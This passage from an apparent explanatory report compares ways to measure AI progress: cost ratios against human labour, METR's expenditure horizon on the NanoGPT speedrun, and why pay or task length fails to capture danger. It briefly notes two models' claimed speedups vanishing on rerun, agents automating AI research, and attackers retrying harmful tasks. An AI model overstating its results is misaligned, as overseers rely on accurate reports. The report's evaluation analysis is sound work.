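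A 2026 reanalysis of METR's individual runs reached the opposite conclusion. For tasks close to each model's 50% horizon, it divided the AI's cost on successful runs by the human cost. The typical ratio was around 3%, with no upward trend from one model to the next. Capping the AI's spending at 1/32 of the human cost left the doubling time since 2024 at around three months.

The two analyses disagree mainly because they measure cost differently. A model's fitted horizon depends partly on its successes on tasks much longer than the horizon, and the budget has to cover those expensive runs. Ord divides that budget by the shorter horizon, which raises the hourly cost. GPT-5 needed a budget of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon between one and two hours, but its successful runs on tasks of that length cost a median of $1.29.

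The reanalysis gives an estimate closer to what a buyer would pay, since a company can set a low spending limit and still get most of the successes. It is also better evidence about the trend because it uses more and newer models. But successful runs are probably cheaper than average for their length, and the 3% figure leaves out the cost of failures and checking. Counting failed runs raised the ratio for some models but did not create an upward trend.

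Checking an AI's work can easily cost more than the AI, as in GDPval's cost analysis. For example, an engineer might do a two-hour task for $240. An AI attempt at 3% of that price costs $7.20, and 20 minutes of an engineer's time to check it costs $40. If half of attempts fail and the engineer then does the task by hand, the expected total is $167. The saving is about 30%, although the AI is 97% cheaper than the engineer. For such tasks, greater reliability or cheaper checking would do more to make buyers switch than a further fall in the price of AI.

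A single ratio works less well for open-ended work, where the result keeps improving as the buyer spends more. For such work, METR (2026) introduced the expenditure horizon, in a July post of the same name, as the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent does better below that budget and the person above it. Unlike a dollar horizon, the expenditure horizon depends on the AI's cost.

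METR tested the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two of them, used a language model's estimates for the rest, and concluded that a further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then gave six AI models budgets of up to $10,000 each to improve the March 2026 record.

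GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had expenditure horizons of zero, because their apparent improvements disappeared when METR reran the results. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a horizon of $3,300 and a final improvement of about 1.5%. The horizons of the two strongest models depend on what METR assumes about human costs.

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
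| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold rise in the assumed human cost makes Opus 4.8's horizon 120 times as long, and the two models change places in the first row. The horizon is therefore unreliable for estimating when a switch will happen unless the human cost is well known. METR also counts improvements that users might reject. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes that account for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's, and would have rejected others as too brittle.

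A sensible buyer may stop paying for AI before spending reaches the expenditure horizon. Suppose an agent achieves a 1% improvement for the first $500 and nothing after that, while a person needs $2,500 to achieve the same improvement. The expenditure horizon is $2,500, but the buyer should stop paying for AI at $500 and hire a person for any further improvement. METR calls the $2,000 difference the cost saving and considers it a somewhat better measure of economic value, though harder to estimate.

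METR compares the best horizon with the roughly $250,000 of labour that people have put into the contest, and concludes that agents working alone have had little effect on the contest so far. They might contribute more when working with people, which the test didn't cover. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its setup used them inefficiently. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the test left out the newest models at the time, including Claude Opus 5. Once an agent beats people at every budget, the curves no longer cross and the expenditure horizon has no finite value, but human-relative cost can still be used.

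Even a correct cost comparison gives only the date when switching to AI starts to save money. Buyers may wait longer because of contracts, liability or distrust. Others may switch before AI is cheaper, if they need the work in an hour and a person would take a week. Autoflation combines the costs and successes of several agents on a fixed set of projects, but it has the same limits.

### When a capability becomes dangerous

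None of the measures weighted by hours or dollars can answer this question alone. Wages reflect what employers pay for legitimate work, and they have little to do with how much damage someone can do with a skill. Wage weights would count an hour of a $300-an-hour tax adviser's work more than seven times as much as an hour of a $40-an-hour administrator's, even though the administrator may know how to disable a hospital's records and the adviser may know nothing that could hurt anyone.

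Averaging can also hide a dangerous capability. It may consist of one task among thousands, so an AI could learn it without any visible change in its weighted score. If the task takes two hours in a set totaling 10,000 hours, success adds 0.02 percentage points to the time-weighted score. Weighting tasks by expected damage would address this in principle, but estimates of rare disasters are very uncertain, and a few of those estimates would dominate the result.

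Task length is useful to measure because many harmful plans have several stages, and an AI that loses track after ten minutes can't carry them out alone. Length is also relevant to whether AI could speed up its own development. According to METR's review, the system card for Claude Opus 5 compares the model's results on AI research tasks with what people achieved in a fixed time, such as 8 or 40 hours. METR adds in its post on the expenditure horizon that if agents outperformed people at every budget across the most advanced AI research, this would count as "automated AI R&D" under many companies' safety policies.

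But a short task can be dangerous too. An expert might need only a few minutes to spot the error that makes a beginner's weapon design fail. The task looks trivial when measured in the expert's time, but the beginner might never have managed it alone. The relevant comparison is between what people can do with the AI and what they could do without it, and a time horizon measures neither.

A 50% success rate is also the wrong threshold for many threats, because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. With a 5% chance on each independent attempt, 50 attempts succeed at least once 92% of the time. On the slope typical of METR's software tasks, the 5% horizon is 30 times as long as the 50% horizon, so a model with a two-hour horizon would have a 5% chance on a 60-hour task. Retrying helps less if the model tends to fail the same task every time, as it often does on METR's tasks,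 or if the attempts alert the defenders. Accidents can require a threshold far above 50%, since an AI that makes a serious mistake once in a thousand runs may be too dangerous to put in charge of a power grid.

A forecast of danger needs direct tests of the harmful capability, with people who have the skills and resources of likely attackers. It also needs evidence on who can get access to the model, how well its safeguards work and how quickly defenders could respond. A rising time horizon is a reason to run those tests sooner, but they are still necessary when the horizon is short.

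### Measures, data needs and failures

| Question | Measure | Further data needed | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| When can AI carry out long projects alone? | Time horizon, at the reliability the project requires | Results on long tasks of the same kind | Human time may not track difficulty for other work or much longer projects |
| How many working hours or jobs are affected? | Time-weighted share, scaled by each occupation's total hours | Adoption, demand, hiring and the order of tasks in each job | Work that AI can do need not become lost jobs |
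| How much could output or the wage bill change? | Dollar-weighted share, multiplied by cost savings | Actual savings, price changes, bottlenecks and labour's share of income | Current cost shares become wrong when changes are large |
| When will buyers switch to AI? | Human-relative cost, or the expenditure horizon for open-ended work | Costs of failed attempts, checking and human labour at the same quality | Buyers may move earlier or later than the costs suggest, and the expenditure horizon is sensitive to the assumed human cost |
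| When does a capability become dangerous? | Direct tests of the capability, with the time horizon as a supplement | Likely attackers' skills, access, safeguards and possible damage | Neither pay nor length measures harm |
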